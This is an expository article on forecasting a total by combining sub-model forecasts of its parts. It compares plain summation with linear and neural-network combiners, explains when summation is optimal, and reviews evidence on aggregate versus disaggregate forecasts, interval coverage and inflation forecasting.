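# Combining component forecasts into a total: plain summation and learned combiners

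## What does it mean to combine forecasts from sub-models?

Many quantities that people forecast are sums. National electricity demand is the total demand of all the regions, a retailer's sales are the sales of its stores, and a consumer price index is a weighted total of the prices of food, rent, fuel and other items. A forecaster can model the total directly, or build a separate model for each part and combine their forecasts. The obvious way to combine them is to add them up, but the forecaster can also weight them, using weights estimated from past forecasts and outcomes, or train a small neural network to combine them.

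Some notation helps. The *total*, y, is the series to forecast. Its *components* x₁, x₂, …, xₖ are series that make it up, so that

y = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ.

A *sub-model* forecasts one component of the total, y. The component forecasts are f₁, f₂, …, fₖ, and the merged forecast of the total is ŷ. A *direct forecast* comes from a model of y and uses no components. *The Sum and Its Parts*, a study of how firms forecast demand, gives the example of a retailer that needs a forecast for each store, to manage that store's stock, and another for the whole region, to manage its distribution centre. The retailer can forecast the regional figure directly from regional data or add up the store forecasts.

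### Where the components come from

Some totals have real parts that somebody counts separately. Athanasopoulos (2014), in *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*, uses domestic tourism in Australia, which divides into 7 states, 27 zones and 76 regions. The 76 regional series add up to the national one. The national figure also divides by purpose of travel (holidays, visits to friends and relatives, business, other), and crossing the purposes with the regions gives 304 series at the lowest level. The number of components is therefore partly the forecaster's choice, since 4, 7, 76 or 304 components all sum to the same y. A total can also divide by time, as Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025) point out in *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*. For instance, a day's electricity demand is the sum of 24 hourly demands. The "bottom-up" approach,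 described in *11.2 Single level approaches* in OTexts' online forecasting textbook, is to forecast every series at the lowest level and sum the results.

A price index is a weighted sum, but it becomes a plain sum if each component includes its official weight. For example, if the statistical office gives food a weight of 0.15, the food component x₁ is 0.15 times the food price index.

Other components are statistical parts that nobody observes and the forecaster computes from the total. The usual split is into a slow trend, a seasonal pattern that repeats each year, and a remainder. OTexts' *6.8 Forecasting with decomposition* does this for an index of new orders for electrical equipment. A smoothing procedure separates the seasonal part from the seasonally adjusted part, which holds the trend and the remainder. Each part is forecast separately, and the forecast for next March is the latest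 seasonally adjusted value plus last March's seasonal effect. When seasonal swings grow with the level of the series, the parts multiply instead of adding, and taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum. An algorithm can also choose the parts. *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid* (Büyükşahin and Ertekin, 2018) splits a series into several oscillating sub-series and a residue, forecasts each one and adds up the forecasts.

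For a learned combiner, it matters whether the parts are real or statistical. The number of visitors to a region is eventually observed, so its forecast can be checked. A seasonal component is an estimate that can change when the next year's data arrive, which leaves the total, y, as the only firm outcome.

Components can also come from a model's own mistakes. Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, started a long line of such methods. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a standard linear model. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, usually after differencing the series to remove a trend. Zhang assumed that a series is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, and that ARIMA can capture only the linear one. The procedure runs as follows. Fit ARIMA to the series and call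 its forecast L̂ₜ, where t marks the period. Compute the residual, which is what ARIMA missed:

rₜ = yₜ − L̂ₜ.

Train a neural network h to predict each residual from the q residuals before it, and add its prediction to the ARIMA forecast:

r̂ₜ = h(rₜ₋₁, …, rₜ₋q)

ŷₜ = L̂ₜ + r̂ₜ.

In the notation above, f₁ is L̂ₜ and f₂ is r̂ₜ. The components are unusual because the first is the ARIMA forecast itself, so f₁ matches x₁ with no error, and the second is whatever remains of y. The error of the sum is therefore the network's error on the residual. If the network always returned zero, the hybrid would be plain ARIMA, so the second stage helps only when its predictions are closer to the residuals than zero is.

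Hybrids that add a neural network's forecast of the residuals to a linear model's forecast often do not beat a single model. In *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested this method on nine monthly American series of retail sales and industrial output, using a purely autoregressive model in place of ARIMA. The hybrid beat the linear model on six of the nine, though by under 2 per cent on three of those six. On total retail sales, its root mean squared error was about 32 per cent larger than the linear model's (727 against 552). The residuals there were close to random, and the network's forecasts of them were less accurate than forecasting zero. A single model, either linear or a neural network, beat the hybrid on five of the nine series.

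Büyükşahin and Ertekin got more favourable results for Zhang's hybrid. They re-ran it on sunspot counts, Canadian lynx trappings, the pound–dollar exchange rate and Turkish electricity prices, and its mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) was lower than either single model's on all four. Compared with the better single model, the hybrid's mean squared error was lower by 25 per cent for the lynx, about 6 per cent for sunspots, 4 per cent for electricity and half a per cent for the exchange rate. The lynx result comes from a test period of 14 years.

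In the hybrid, the residual is y minus the ARIMA forecast, so the two always add up to y, whatever process generated the data. Several authors nevertheless blame the hybrid's failures on the addition. Panja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting*, object that the linear and nonlinear parts may not be additive, and Taskaya-Temizel and Casey raise the possibility that they multiply. If the true parts do multiply, the forecast of the residual can go wrong, because the size of the residual depends on the level of the series and Zhang's network receives only past residuals, with no information about the level. This is a reason to give the network more inputs, and Panja and colleagues feed it past values of the series along with past residuals.

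### Three ways to merge the forecasts

The *plain sum* gives every component forecast a weight of one:

ŷ = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ.

It has nothing to estimate. A *linear combiner* adds a constant and a weight for each forecast:

ŷ = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₖfₖ.

The constant a corrects a steady error in one direction. A weight below one damps a component forecast that swings too widely. A weight can also differ from one because of the other components. If the forecast for one region helps to predict the error in a neighbouring region's forecast, the first forecast's weight will partly reflect that relationship. Least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of squared errors on past data, is the usual way to estimate a and the b's.

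A *neural-network combiner* replaces the linear formula with a flexible function:

ŷ = g(f₁, f₂, …, fₖ).

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of five decades of research, give a compact version of g that Donaldson and Kamstra published in 1996. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

ŷ = a + b₁f₁ + … + bₖfₖ + d₁s(u₁) + … + dₚs(uₚ).

Each u is a constant plus a weighted sum of the rescaled component forecasts, and s is the S-shaped curve s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The p curved terms are the network's hidden units, and Donaldson and Kamstra used at most three. These units allow the effect of one forecast to depend on the level of another. For example, two regional demand forecasts may each be reliable on ordinary days but jointly too high on very hot days, when the grid operator pays factories to shut down. Unlike a fixed weight, a curved term can lower the total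 on those days alone.

Each formula includes the simpler one before it as a special case. Setting every d to zero in the network gives the linear combiner, and setting a to zero and every b to one in the linear combiner gives the plain sum. Many networks leave out the linear terms b₁f₁ + … + bₖfₖ, so they can only approximate the linear combiner. The S-curve is nearly straight close to zero, so a network with small weights going into the curve and large weights coming out can approximate a linear rule as closely as desired over a limited range.

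A more flexible combiner has more values to estimate. The linear combiner has k + 1, and Donaldson and Kamstra's network has (k + 1) + p(k + 2). With Zhang's two components (k = 2) and three hidden units (p = 3), the totals are 3 and 15. With the 76 Australian regions and the same three hidden units, they are 77 and 311.

### Measuring the error

The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, e = y − ŷ. Its average over many periods is the *bias*. Its *variance* measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Mean squared error, or MSE, combines the two:

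MSE = bias² + variance.

A forecast that is always 3 units too low has a bias of 3, a variance of zero and an MSE of 9. A forecast that is 3 units too high half the time and 3 units too low the other half has no bias, but its MSE is also 9. The constant in a linear combiner can correct the first forecast's error but not the second's. Because the MSE squares each error, one miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1. Researchers often report the square root of the MSE, which is in the units of the data, or the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses.

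For the plain sum, the error in the total is the sum of the component errors, and the biases simply add up. The variances do not, because errors can move together. *Covariance* measures this. It is positive when two errors tend to lie on the same side of their averages and negative when they tend to lie on opposite sides. For two components,

variance(e₁ + e₂) = variance(e₁) + variance(e₂) + 2 × covariance(e₁, e₂).

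If two errors each have a variance of 4, the variance of their sum is 8 when they are unrelated, 16 when they are perfectly correlated and zero when they always cancel. If 76 regions of equal size each have a typical forecast error of 10 per cent, the typical error of the national sum is about 1.1 per cent when the regional errors are unrelated. It stays at 10 per cent when they all move together, for example because every sub-model missed the same jump in fuel prices.

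These measures mean little when computed on the data used to fit the models. The network includes the linear combiner as a special case, and the linear combiner includes the plain sum, so a well-trained network will always have the lowest MSE on its training data, even if its extra terms fit only noise. Forecasters therefore use *out-of-sample* testing, in which they hold back the latest stretch of data, fit everything on the earlier stretch, and score the forecasts on the part held back. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* warns that anyone who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest error in the held-back period may overfit that period too.

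A learned combiner needs even more care because it is a second model on top of the sub-models. The sub-models' errors on their own training data understate their errors on new data, so the combiner should be trained on their forecasts for periods outside that training data, then tested on a later period. If the components come from a statistical decomposition, the split into trend and season must also use only data from before the forecast date. Short series make all this hard because they leave few months for testing, and in a 12-month test one unusual month makes up a twelfth of the score. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey kept 12 months for choosing models and 12 for the final test, and acknowledged that this was less than ideal.

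### Adding parts and averaging rivals

Research on "forecast combination" mostly concerns several forecasters or models predicting the same quantity, which is a different problem from combining forecasts of the parts of a total. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1906 visited a contest to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the truth. Averaging made sense because each guess was an estimate of the whole weight. If a butcher had instead estimated the weight of each cut, those estimates would need to be added.

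Which weights make sense depends on whether the sub-models forecast the same quantity or different parts of a total. If they forecast the same quantity and each is right on average, a weighted combination is also right on average as long as the weights sum to one. The simplest choice is to give each of the k forecasts a weight of 1/k, which is called the *equal-weight average*. If they forecast different parts and each is right on average for its own part, the combination is right on average for the total, whatever the sizes of the parts, only if every weight is one, so the weights sum to k.

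If k forecasts have uncorrelated errors of equal variance, averaging them as rival forecasts of the same quantity divides the error variance by k, while adding them as parts of a total multiplies it by k. The sum still has a smaller relative error than its parts, because the total is larger than any one of them.

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey distinguish ensembles from cooperative combinations by the purpose of the models. An ensemble consists of redundant models built for the same task, to reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. In a cooperative combination, each model supplies part of the solution. The same pair of model types can be used either way. ARIMA and a neural network form an ensemble when both forecast the whole series, and their forecasts should be averaged. In Zhang's hybrid, the network forecasts ARIMA's residuals, so its forecast should be added to ARIMA's.

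Wang and colleagues leave forecasts of generated sub-series out of their review, but note that the methods they cover can also combine such forecasts. Some of the methods need changing first. For example, a common regression for combining competing forecasts of the same quantity forces the weights to sum to one, and some versions also forbid negative weights. If both rules were applied to forecasts for Australia's seven states, the national forecast could be no larger than the largest state forecast.

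## When is the plain sum the best possible forecast?

The plain sum is the best possible forecast of the total when every component forecast is a conditional expectation given the same data. Write Ω for the *information set*, the data that the forecaster holds on the forecast date. The *conditional expectation* E(y | Ω) is the mean of y over all the outcomes that remain possible given Ω, each weighted by its probability. For any forecast g,

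E[(y − g)² | Ω] = var(y | Ω) + (E(y | Ω) − g)².

Only the last term depends on g, and it is zero when g equals the conditional expectation, so no other forecast has a lower mean squared error. The result for sums then takes two lines:

y = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ

E(y | Ω) = E(x₁ | Ω) + E(x₂ | Ω) + … + E(xₖ | Ω).

The second line holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So if each fᵢ equals E(xᵢ | Ω), the plain sum equals E(y | Ω). Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, prove this for hierarchies of totals and subtotals, and point out that it holds for any information set.

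The mean of a total is the sum of the component means however the components are related, so the plain sum does not require independent components. Dependence affects the size of the error but not the best forecast. Suppose two beach kiosks share 200 customers a day, and chance decides which of them gets 150 and which gets 50. Each kiosk's mean is 100, and the sum of 200 is exactly right every day. If the weather instead drives both, so that each kiosk gets 150 customers on a sunny day and 50 on a dull one, with equal probability, the means are still 100 and the best forecast of the total is still 200. The total is now always 100 or 300, so the forecast is off by 100 every day.

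Under these conditions, a learned combiner cannot improve on the plain sum. The ideal linear combiner has a constant of zero and weights of one, so estimating the weights from a limited record can only move them away from their ideal values. Learning the weights is justified only if at least one of the conditions fails.

### Sub-models that use only their own history

Forecasters usually fit each sub-model to the past of its own component. Even if each forecast is the best possible given that component's history, the sum can be less accurate than the best forecast given all the histories. If flu cases in one region tend to rise a week after cases in a neighbouring region, a sub-model fitted only to the first region's past will miss the early warning. One series *Granger-causes* another when its past improves a forecast that already uses the other's own past. Nguyen and colleagues observe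 that own-history forecasts lose no accuracy only if no component Granger-causes any other, a condition they consider very unlikely in real data.

The plain sum can be the best possible forecast even when the components are strongly correlated. Suppose each of two components equals half its previous value plus a new shock, and the two shocks in any period have a correlation of 0.9. The best forecast of each component is half its own last value, whatever happened to the other. Adding these two forecasts therefore gives the best forecast of the total.

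Nguyen and colleagues built a small example in which the histories do help each other. A hidden factor z drives two components:

zₜ = 0.6zₜ₋₁ + vₜ

x₁ₜ = 1 + 0.8zₜ + u₁ₜ

x₂ₜ = 1 + 0.8zₜ + u₂ₜ.

The shocks v, u₁ and u₂ are independent with variance 1. The forecaster can't observe z and has to infer it from the noisy components, so using both gives a better estimate than using one. The process implies an MSE for the total of 5.04 when the forecaster adds forecasts that each use only their own component's history, and 4.99 when each forecast uses both histories. Ignoring the other component's history therefore raises the MSE by only 1 per cent.

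The gain over the plain sum is much larger when one sub-model has information that the others lack. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a finance ministry that knows the schedule of government payments when it forecasts government spending. In their second experiment, the forecast of x₂ uses next period's z, while the forecast of x₁ uses only the history of x₁. The plain sum has an MSE of 2.8 for the total. The best forecast is 2 + 1.6z, which is twice the forecast of x₂, and its MSE is 2.0. The ideal weights are zero on the x₁ forecast and two on the x₂ forecast, although both forecasts are right on average. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the MSEs of the total and both components added up to 7.78 for the separate forecasts. Regressing each series on all the forecasts reduced this to 3.95, which matches the theoretical minimum of 4 apart from simulation error.

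### Joint, separate and direct forecasts

Lütkepohl (1987), in *Forecasting Contemporaneously Aggregated Estimated Processes*, compared these losses with the loss from ignoring the components altogether. He considered three forecasts of a total: the sum of component forecasts made jointly from all the components' histories, the sum of forecasts made from each component's own history, and a direct forecast from the total's past. His theory covers vector ARMA processes, in which each component depends linearly on past values and past shocks of every component.

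If the forecaster knows the process, the joint forecast has an MSE no higher than that of the direct forecast or the sum of own-history forecasts, because it uses all the data that they use. Either of those two can have the lower MSE, as Grigoletto (2015) notes in summarising the theory in *Comparing density forecasts of aggregated time series via bootstrap*. In the hidden-factor example, the direct forecast has the lower MSE, 4.99 against 5.04. The two components are equally noisy, so the history of their total contains all the information about z that their separate histories contain.

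When components behave differently, the order reverses, and the sum of component forecasts beats the direct forecast of the total. Take two independent components, one equal to 0.9 times its previous value plus a shock and the other pure noise, with both shocks of variance 1. Summing forecasts made from each component's own history gives a one-step MSE of 2.00. The direct forecast's MSE is 2.48 because the total's history isn't enough to tell whether a high total yesterday came from the persistent component and will mostly last, or from the noise and will vanish.

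For independent components, the sum of own-history forecasts is the joint forecast, and it beats the direct forecast unless all the components have the same pattern of correlation over time. *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights* (Lütkepohl, 2010) gives the general condition under which the joint and direct forecasts coincide. With fixed weights, a shock's effect on the total must fade along the same path whichever component it first hits. Lütkepohl regards this condition as very restrictive, so component data should usually help at short horizons. For stationary series, the advantage disappears at long horizons because every forecast approaches the series' fixed mean. It can persist for series that don't return to a fixed mean.

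Two forecasts can also be equally accurate without being identical. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2009), in *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?*, show that Lütkepohl's condition is sufficient but not necessary for equal MSEs.

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the process, and Lütkepohl warns that estimation error can reverse the ranking. A joint model of twelve components with four lags has 576 lag coefficients, while a direct model with four lags has four. Grigoletto simulated small cases with a starting sample of 100 observations. For two independent components with identical dynamics, the joint model's root mean squared error was 0.6 per cent above the direct forecast's because of the extra coefficients. For two processes in which the components affect each other, it was 16 and 11 per cent lower one step ahead, but 2 per cent lower and 2 per cent higher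 two steps ahead. Summing forecasts based on each component's own history gave errors about 1 per cent above the direct forecast's in both processes one step ahead.

### Quarters that add up to a year

The condition of equal information is easy to meet when the components are successive periods of one series, because a single model forecasts all of them from the same history. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, prove that the plain sum is then optimal in a simple case, where the total is the sum of k consecutive values of an AR(1) series. In such a series, each value is φ times the previous value plus a shock.

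Suppose quarterly data follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.8 and shocks of variance 1. If the last quarter's value, measured from the mean, is x, the forecasts for the next four quarters are 0.8x, 0.64x, 0.512x and 0.41x, which sum to 2.36x. The error variance of this annual forecast is 18.9. A model fitted only to annual totals has an error variance of 23.1, even with the correct form and parameters, because it gives the first quarter of last year the same weight as the last quarter, which is a much better guide to what comes next.

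The theorem concerns *reconciliation*, the adjustment of forecasts of a total and its components so that they add up. Neubauer and Filzmoser consider all linear adjustments that keep the forecasts unbiased, and look for the one with the smallest sum of error variances. In their setting this gives the annual forecast a weight of zero and each quarterly forecast a weight of one. The proof turns on the covariances of the errors. Write e* for the error of the annual model and e₁, …, eₖ for the errors of the quarterly forecasts. Then for every quarter i,

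cov(e*, eᵢ) = cov(e₁ + … + eₖ, eᵢ).

The gap between the annual forecast and the sum of the quarterly ones equals e₁ + … + eₖ − e*. By the equation above, this gap is uncorrelated with every quarterly error, so it does not help correct any quarterly forecast.

The theorem assumes an AR(1) series, a forecast one total period ahead, and a forecaster who knows the true covariances of the errors. The conclusion doesn't require an AR(1) series. The two-line proof works for any process whose quarterly forecasts are conditional expectations given the whole quarterly history, because that history contains the annual history. In Neubauer and Filzmoser's simulations of ARMA models with up to two autoregressive and two moving-average terms, the plain sum and reconciliation also performed equally well in large samples.

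With estimated models, the plain sum often forecast new data better than reconciliation with a fully estimated error covariance matrix. For φ between 0.5 and 0.9 and 100 total periods, the plain sum's out-of-sample MSE for the total was 17 per cent below the direct forecast's, and reconciliation's was 15 per cent below. With only 20 total periods and weak correlation (φ between −0.5 and 0.5), the plain sum was 4 per cent better than the direct forecast and reconciliation was 9 per cent worse. Reconciliation looked better on the training data in both cases, which suggests that it had partly fitted noise in the estimated covariances.

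To test the effect of fitting the wrong model, Neubauer and Filzmoser then generated short-period data from a process with one autoregressive and one moving-average term and fitted models with zero to two of each. Leaving out the autoregressive term made the plain sum much less accurate. A model without that term misses the series' persistence, so its errors tend to have the same sign for several periods and add up in the sum. A wrong number of moving-average terms hardly mattered, and extra autoregressive terms did little harm because their estimated coefficients were close to zero. Misspecifying the model for the total also mattered much less.

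Results on real data were mixed. Neubauer and Filzmoser added weekly forecasts of attendances at British emergency departments into monthly ones, and the MSE was 9 per cent lower than that of the direct monthly forecasts. For Australian wool production, adding quarterly forecasts into annual ones gave more than twice the MSE of the direct annual forecasts, though the test covered only six years. Across five larger collections of series, the plain sum and fully estimated reconciliation ranked about equally out of sample.

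### The error of a sum

Dependence between the components does affect the uncertainty of the total. As with two components, the error variance of the total is the sum of the component error variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of errors. Ten components form 45 pairs. If every error has variance 1, the error variance of the total is 10 when the errors are uncorrelated and 10 + 2 × 45 × 0.3 = 37 when every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

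With normally distributed errors, a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the forecast, which is ±6.2 with a variance of 10 and ±11.9 with a variance of 37. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence would publish the narrower interval, which would contain the outcome only about 69 per cent of the time. Coverage falls further as the number of components grows. With 100 components and the same correlation of 0.3, the true variance is 3,070 instead of 100, and an interval that assumes independence would contain the outcome about 28 per cent of the time.

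*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (2025) compares ways of turning day-ahead forecasts for individual solar sites into an interval for their total output. Clouds and haze affect many sites at once, so the site errors tend to move together. Intervals calculated by assuming independent errors were about a tenth as wide as those from a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen pattern of dependence. The 90 per cent intervals that assumed independence contained at most 30 per cent of the outcomes at any time of day.

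*Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) compares two models of retail sales, one that treats stores as independent and one that allows for their dependence. The best point forecasts have the same expected loss in both, but the independent model greatly understates the uncertainty about total sales, which a forecaster who checks only the point forecasts would not notice.

The simplest remedy is to use the variance of the summed forecast's past errors, which already includes every covariance, so there is no need to estimate 45 of them. This requires a fairly long and stable record, and it gives one typical width for all periods. A joint model can instead produce the whole distribution. *Aggregate Density Forecasting from Disaggregate Components Using Large VARs* (Cobb, 2017) fitted joint models to the twelve components of GDP and of consumer prices in Germany, France and the United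 Kingdom. Each random draw from such a model gives one possible future for all twelve components, which are added with their official weights to give one possible total. Thousands of draws approximate the total's distribution. The resulting forecasts had realistic spreads and were about as accurate as single-series models of the total, or more so.

Modelling the dependence does not guarantee correct intervals, because errors in the site forecasts carry over into the total. For renewable energy, *CoCopula* (2026) therefore adds a conformal calibration step that adjusts the width of the intervals according to how often earlier ones missed. Forecasts with a low MSE can also have incorrect intervals. Grigoletto simulated a pair of related components for which, in theory, the direct forecast and the sum of own-history forecasts have the same one-step MSE. Three steps ahead, a test of interval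 coverage rejected the summed forecasts in 40 per cent of the simulations and the direct forecasts in 24 per cent. A likely reason is that the resampling treated each component separately, which lost the correlation of 0.3 between their shocks.

### Medians, logarithms and quantiles

The two-line proof applies only to means. Under absolute error the best forecast is the median, and the median of a total is generally not the sum of the component medians. Suppose ten independent components are lognormal (their logarithms are normally distributed), each with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1. Occasional very large values pull each component's mean above its median, to e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the mean of the total is about 16.5. The medians sum to 10, but the median of the total is about 15, so a forecast of 10 would be too low in more than four periods out of five.

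Sub-models often produce medians without the forecaster intending it. Forecasters commonly model the logarithm of sales and take the exponential of the forecast, which gives the median of sales if the errors on the log scale are symmetric. *Transformations and adjustments*, a textbook section, warns about this with the example of regional sales forecasts that must add up to a national one, and the documentation of the forecasting package fable describes a correction. For normal errors with log variance σ², multiplying each forecast by e^(σ²/2) turns the median into the mean. This raises the forecast by half a per cent when σ is 0.1 and by 13 per cent when σ is 0.5. Without the correction, every component forecast is too low and the shortfalls add up. A learned combiner can also fix this particular fault. In the ten-component example, a weight of 1.65 on each forecast has the same effect as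 the correction.

A sub-model trained to minimise absolute error also estimates a median, so a forecaster who plans to add the forecasts should train the sub-models on squared error.

Adding other quantiles fails in a similar way. For ten components with normal errors of variance 1, the 95th percentile of each is 1.64 above its forecast, so adding them puts the total's 95th percentile 16.4 above its forecast. The correct figure is 5.2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 10.0 if the correlations are 0.3. The sum would be right only if all ten errors were perfectly correlated. In the solar comparison, intervals made by adding site quantiles were about twice as wide as the copula's. Between 9 am and 1 pm they contained every outcome at all confidence levels, even levels where they should have missed many.

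Products break the rule too. If a series is a trend T times a seasonal factor S, then

E(TS) = E(T) × E(S) + cov(T, S).

Multiplying two mean forecasts is therefore correct only when the parts are uncorrelated given the forecaster's data. Sums don't need this assumption, although people wrongly apply it to them.

### Totals with changing weights

Many official totals contain a product of this kind. Lütkepohl's example is the European Union's unemployment rate, an average of national rates weighted by each country's share of the labour force. Those shares change over time, and new member states have joined. If the forecaster already knows next period's weights, they act as constants and the weighted sum of mean forecasts is still the best forecast. If not, forecasting each weighted component also requires a forecast of its weight and the covariance between the two. Consumer price indices and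 GDP growth have the same problem, and Cobb forecast only one quarter ahead partly because the weights for later quarters were not yet available.

Lütkepohl avoids having to know the weights by modelling the total and its components together and forecasting the total from that joint system. The method works for any nonlinear function of the components, such as a total of series modelled in logarithms. It still uses the weights indirectly, because past totals reflect them. If the forecaster knows the process, the joint system's mean squared error is never higher than the direct forecast's, and the two forecasts are identical only when the components do not Granger-cause the total. Grigoletto tested this on a simulated total of five independent components with very different dynamics and random weights. The joint system's root mean squared error was 21 per cent lower than the direct forecast's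 one step ahead and 9 per cent lower three steps ahead.

When past weights are available, the forecaster can also predict them. Brüggemann and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, did this for the combined GDP growth of the United States, Canada and Mexico, where each country's weight is its share of output in the previous quarter. They forecast every growth rate and every weight from its own history, multiplied each growth rate by its weight and added the products. Over 1995–2007, this gave a lower root mean squared error than the direct forecast, by 4 per cent one quarter ahead and 8 per cent a year ahead. When they extended the test to 2010, which took in the financial crisis, the one-quarter gain disappeared and the one-year gain fell to 2 per cent. For money growth in Germany, France and Italy, the gains over 1992–2007 were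 7 per cent one quarter ahead and 2 per cent a year ahead.

Their formula multiplies the two forecasts and leaves out the covariance between weight and growth. This omission is harmless for these data. In the model that Brüggemann and Lütkepohl fitted to the North American series, the typical one-quarter forecast error is about 0.001 for the American weight and about 0.5 percentage points for American growth, so the missing covariance is at most about 0.0005 percentage points one quarter ahead.

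## Is the sum of component forecasts better than a direct forecast of the total?

In theory, a joint forecast of the components is at least as good as a direct forecast of the total. In practice, forecasters have to estimate their models from limited records, so either method can be more accurate. Separate sub-models can follow both energy prices, which can jump and fall back within months, and rents, which tend to move slowly. A direct model has to describe the mixture with one set of coefficients. But every sub-model adds estimation error, and one that uses only its own component's past can miss movements that the components share.

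Estimation error in separate sub-models matters less than their number suggests. Estimating a regression's m coefficients from T periods raises its one-step MSE by a fraction of roughly m/T, compared with using the true coefficients. With four coefficients and 100 periods, the increase is 4 per cent. If ten components have unrelated errors, summing the forecasts of ten such sub-models still raises the MSE of the total by only about 4 per cent, because the estimation errors cancel in the sum to the same extent as the shocks do. A joint model of ten components with four lags of each has 40 coefficients in every equation, which raises the MSE by 40 per cent or more when fitted to the same 100 periods. Separate sub-models avoid this increase by ignoring the links between components, but in some totals those links account for most of the predictable movement.

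### Shared movements too small to see in the parts

Granger (1987) pointed out in *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors* that a factor shared by all the components can largely determine the total even if it is very unimportant in each one. This happens because the shared movements add up in full, while independent movements mostly cancel.

Suppose a total has 1,000 components, each with a variance of 1. One per cent of that variance comes from a shared factor, which equals 0.9 times its previous value plus a shock, and the other 99 per cent is independent noise. In the total, the factor contributes a variance of 1,000² × 0.01 = 10,000 and the noise only 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The best forecast of a component from its own history has an MSE just 0.04 per cent below the component's variance, so the component would look unpredictable in any test. Adding up the 1,000 forecasts gives an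 MSE of about 10,240 for the total, 7 per cent below the total's variance of 10,990. A direct forecast from the total's own past has an MSE of about 3,460, which is 68 per cent below. The direct forecast is more accurate because the noise mostly cancels in the total, leaving the factor clearly visible in the total's history.

Knowing the factor doesn't help a forecaster who builds the sub-models one at a time. Its correlation with each component is 0.1, about one standard error from zero with 100 periods of data, so most selection procedures would drop it from most of the sub-models. Conversely, variables that explain the individual parts very well may be unimportant for the total, a point of Granger's that Pesaran and Chudik (2014) restate in *Aggregation in large dynamic panels*. For example, a street festival may explain a shop's best week of the year but have no visible effect on national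 sales.

The example is extreme because it has many small, noisy components. A hidden factor would matter much less in a consumer price index split into five large groups.

### Putting the component data into a model of the total

A forecaster can also use the components' history without forecasting the components. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, proposed a single model of the total that includes past values of the components among its predictors. Take two components that each depend on last period's values of both:

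x₁ₜ = p₁₁x₁ₜ₋₁ + p₁₂x₂ₜ₋₁ + v₁ₜ

x₂ₜ = p₂₁x₁ₜ₋₁ + p₂₂x₂ₜ₋₁ + v₂ₜ.

Adding the two equations, and writing c₁ for p₁₁ + p₂₁ and c₂ for p₁₂ + p₂₂, gives

yₜ = c₁x₁ₜ₋₁ + c₂x₂ₜ₋₁ + v₁ₜ + v₂ₜ.

Because x₂ₜ₋₁ equals yₜ₋₁ − x₁ₜ₋₁, this is the same as

yₜ = c₂yₜ₋₁ + (c₁ − c₂)x₁ₜ₋₁ + v₁ₜ + v₂ₜ.

Regressing the total on the components' lagged values leaves an error of v₁ₜ + v₂ₜ, exactly the error of the summed joint forecast, so in theory skipping the component forecasts loses no accuracy. The regression has two coefficients to estimate, c₁ and c₂, instead of the joint model's four. With twelve components and four lags, it has 48 instead of 576. In the earlier example of one persistent component and one of pure noise, c₁ is 0.9 and c₂ is zero, and the regression is as accurate as the plain sum. When c₁ equals c₂, the components' history adds no information beyond the total's own history.

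This works in practice only if the coefficients are stable. Hendry and Hubrich list four changes that can disrupt the model: changes in the components' official weights, the correlations among the components, the components' coefficients, and the coefficient on the total's own past. The first three favour a plain model of the total, which doesn't depend on them directly.

Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, extended the theory by showing that a sudden shift in the parameters at the forecast date makes every method less accurate but does not change their ranking. Misspecified models and estimation error do change the ranking, and the forecaster can limit both by selecting a few component series or condensing them into a few factors. In their simulations, adding component data to the model of the total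 improved its forecasts. Their results from forecasting US inflation with sectoral prices, before and after 1984, agreed with the theory and the simulations. Their 2006 results were less uniform, with gains for US and euro-area inflation only in some situations.

### Inflation

Hubrich (2005), in *Forecasting euro area inflation*, compared direct forecasts of the euro area's consumer price index with sums of forecasts of its components. Summing did not necessarily improve forecasts of annual inflation twelve months ahead. Hubrich attributed this to unexpected shocks that pushed several components in the same direction, so their errors did not cancel, even though such cancelling is a common argument for summing. Some components were also volatile and hard to predict, and combining competing forecasts of each component did not solve the problem. Shared shocks can't fully explain why a sum would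 do worse than a direct forecast, because a shock that moves every component also moves the total and affects both forecasts.

Hendry and Hubrich then tested their own method on the same index, using monthly data for 1992–2001 on unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. One month ahead, a model of the total with an automatically selected set of lagged component prices was the most accurate, but only slightly better than an autoregression, which uses only the total's own past. A model with every component did not beat the autoregression. Twelve months ahead, the model with every component was clearly better than the sums of forecasts from models of the components alone, but the autoregression was the best of all. The changes that Hendry and Hubrich warned about occurred during the test. For example, energy's weight fell by 6.5 per cent in 1999 and then rose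 by 3.4 and 5.6 per cent, and the correlation between the two food components changed sign. The twelve-month forecasts cover only about three years of outcomes, too few for reliable significance tests.

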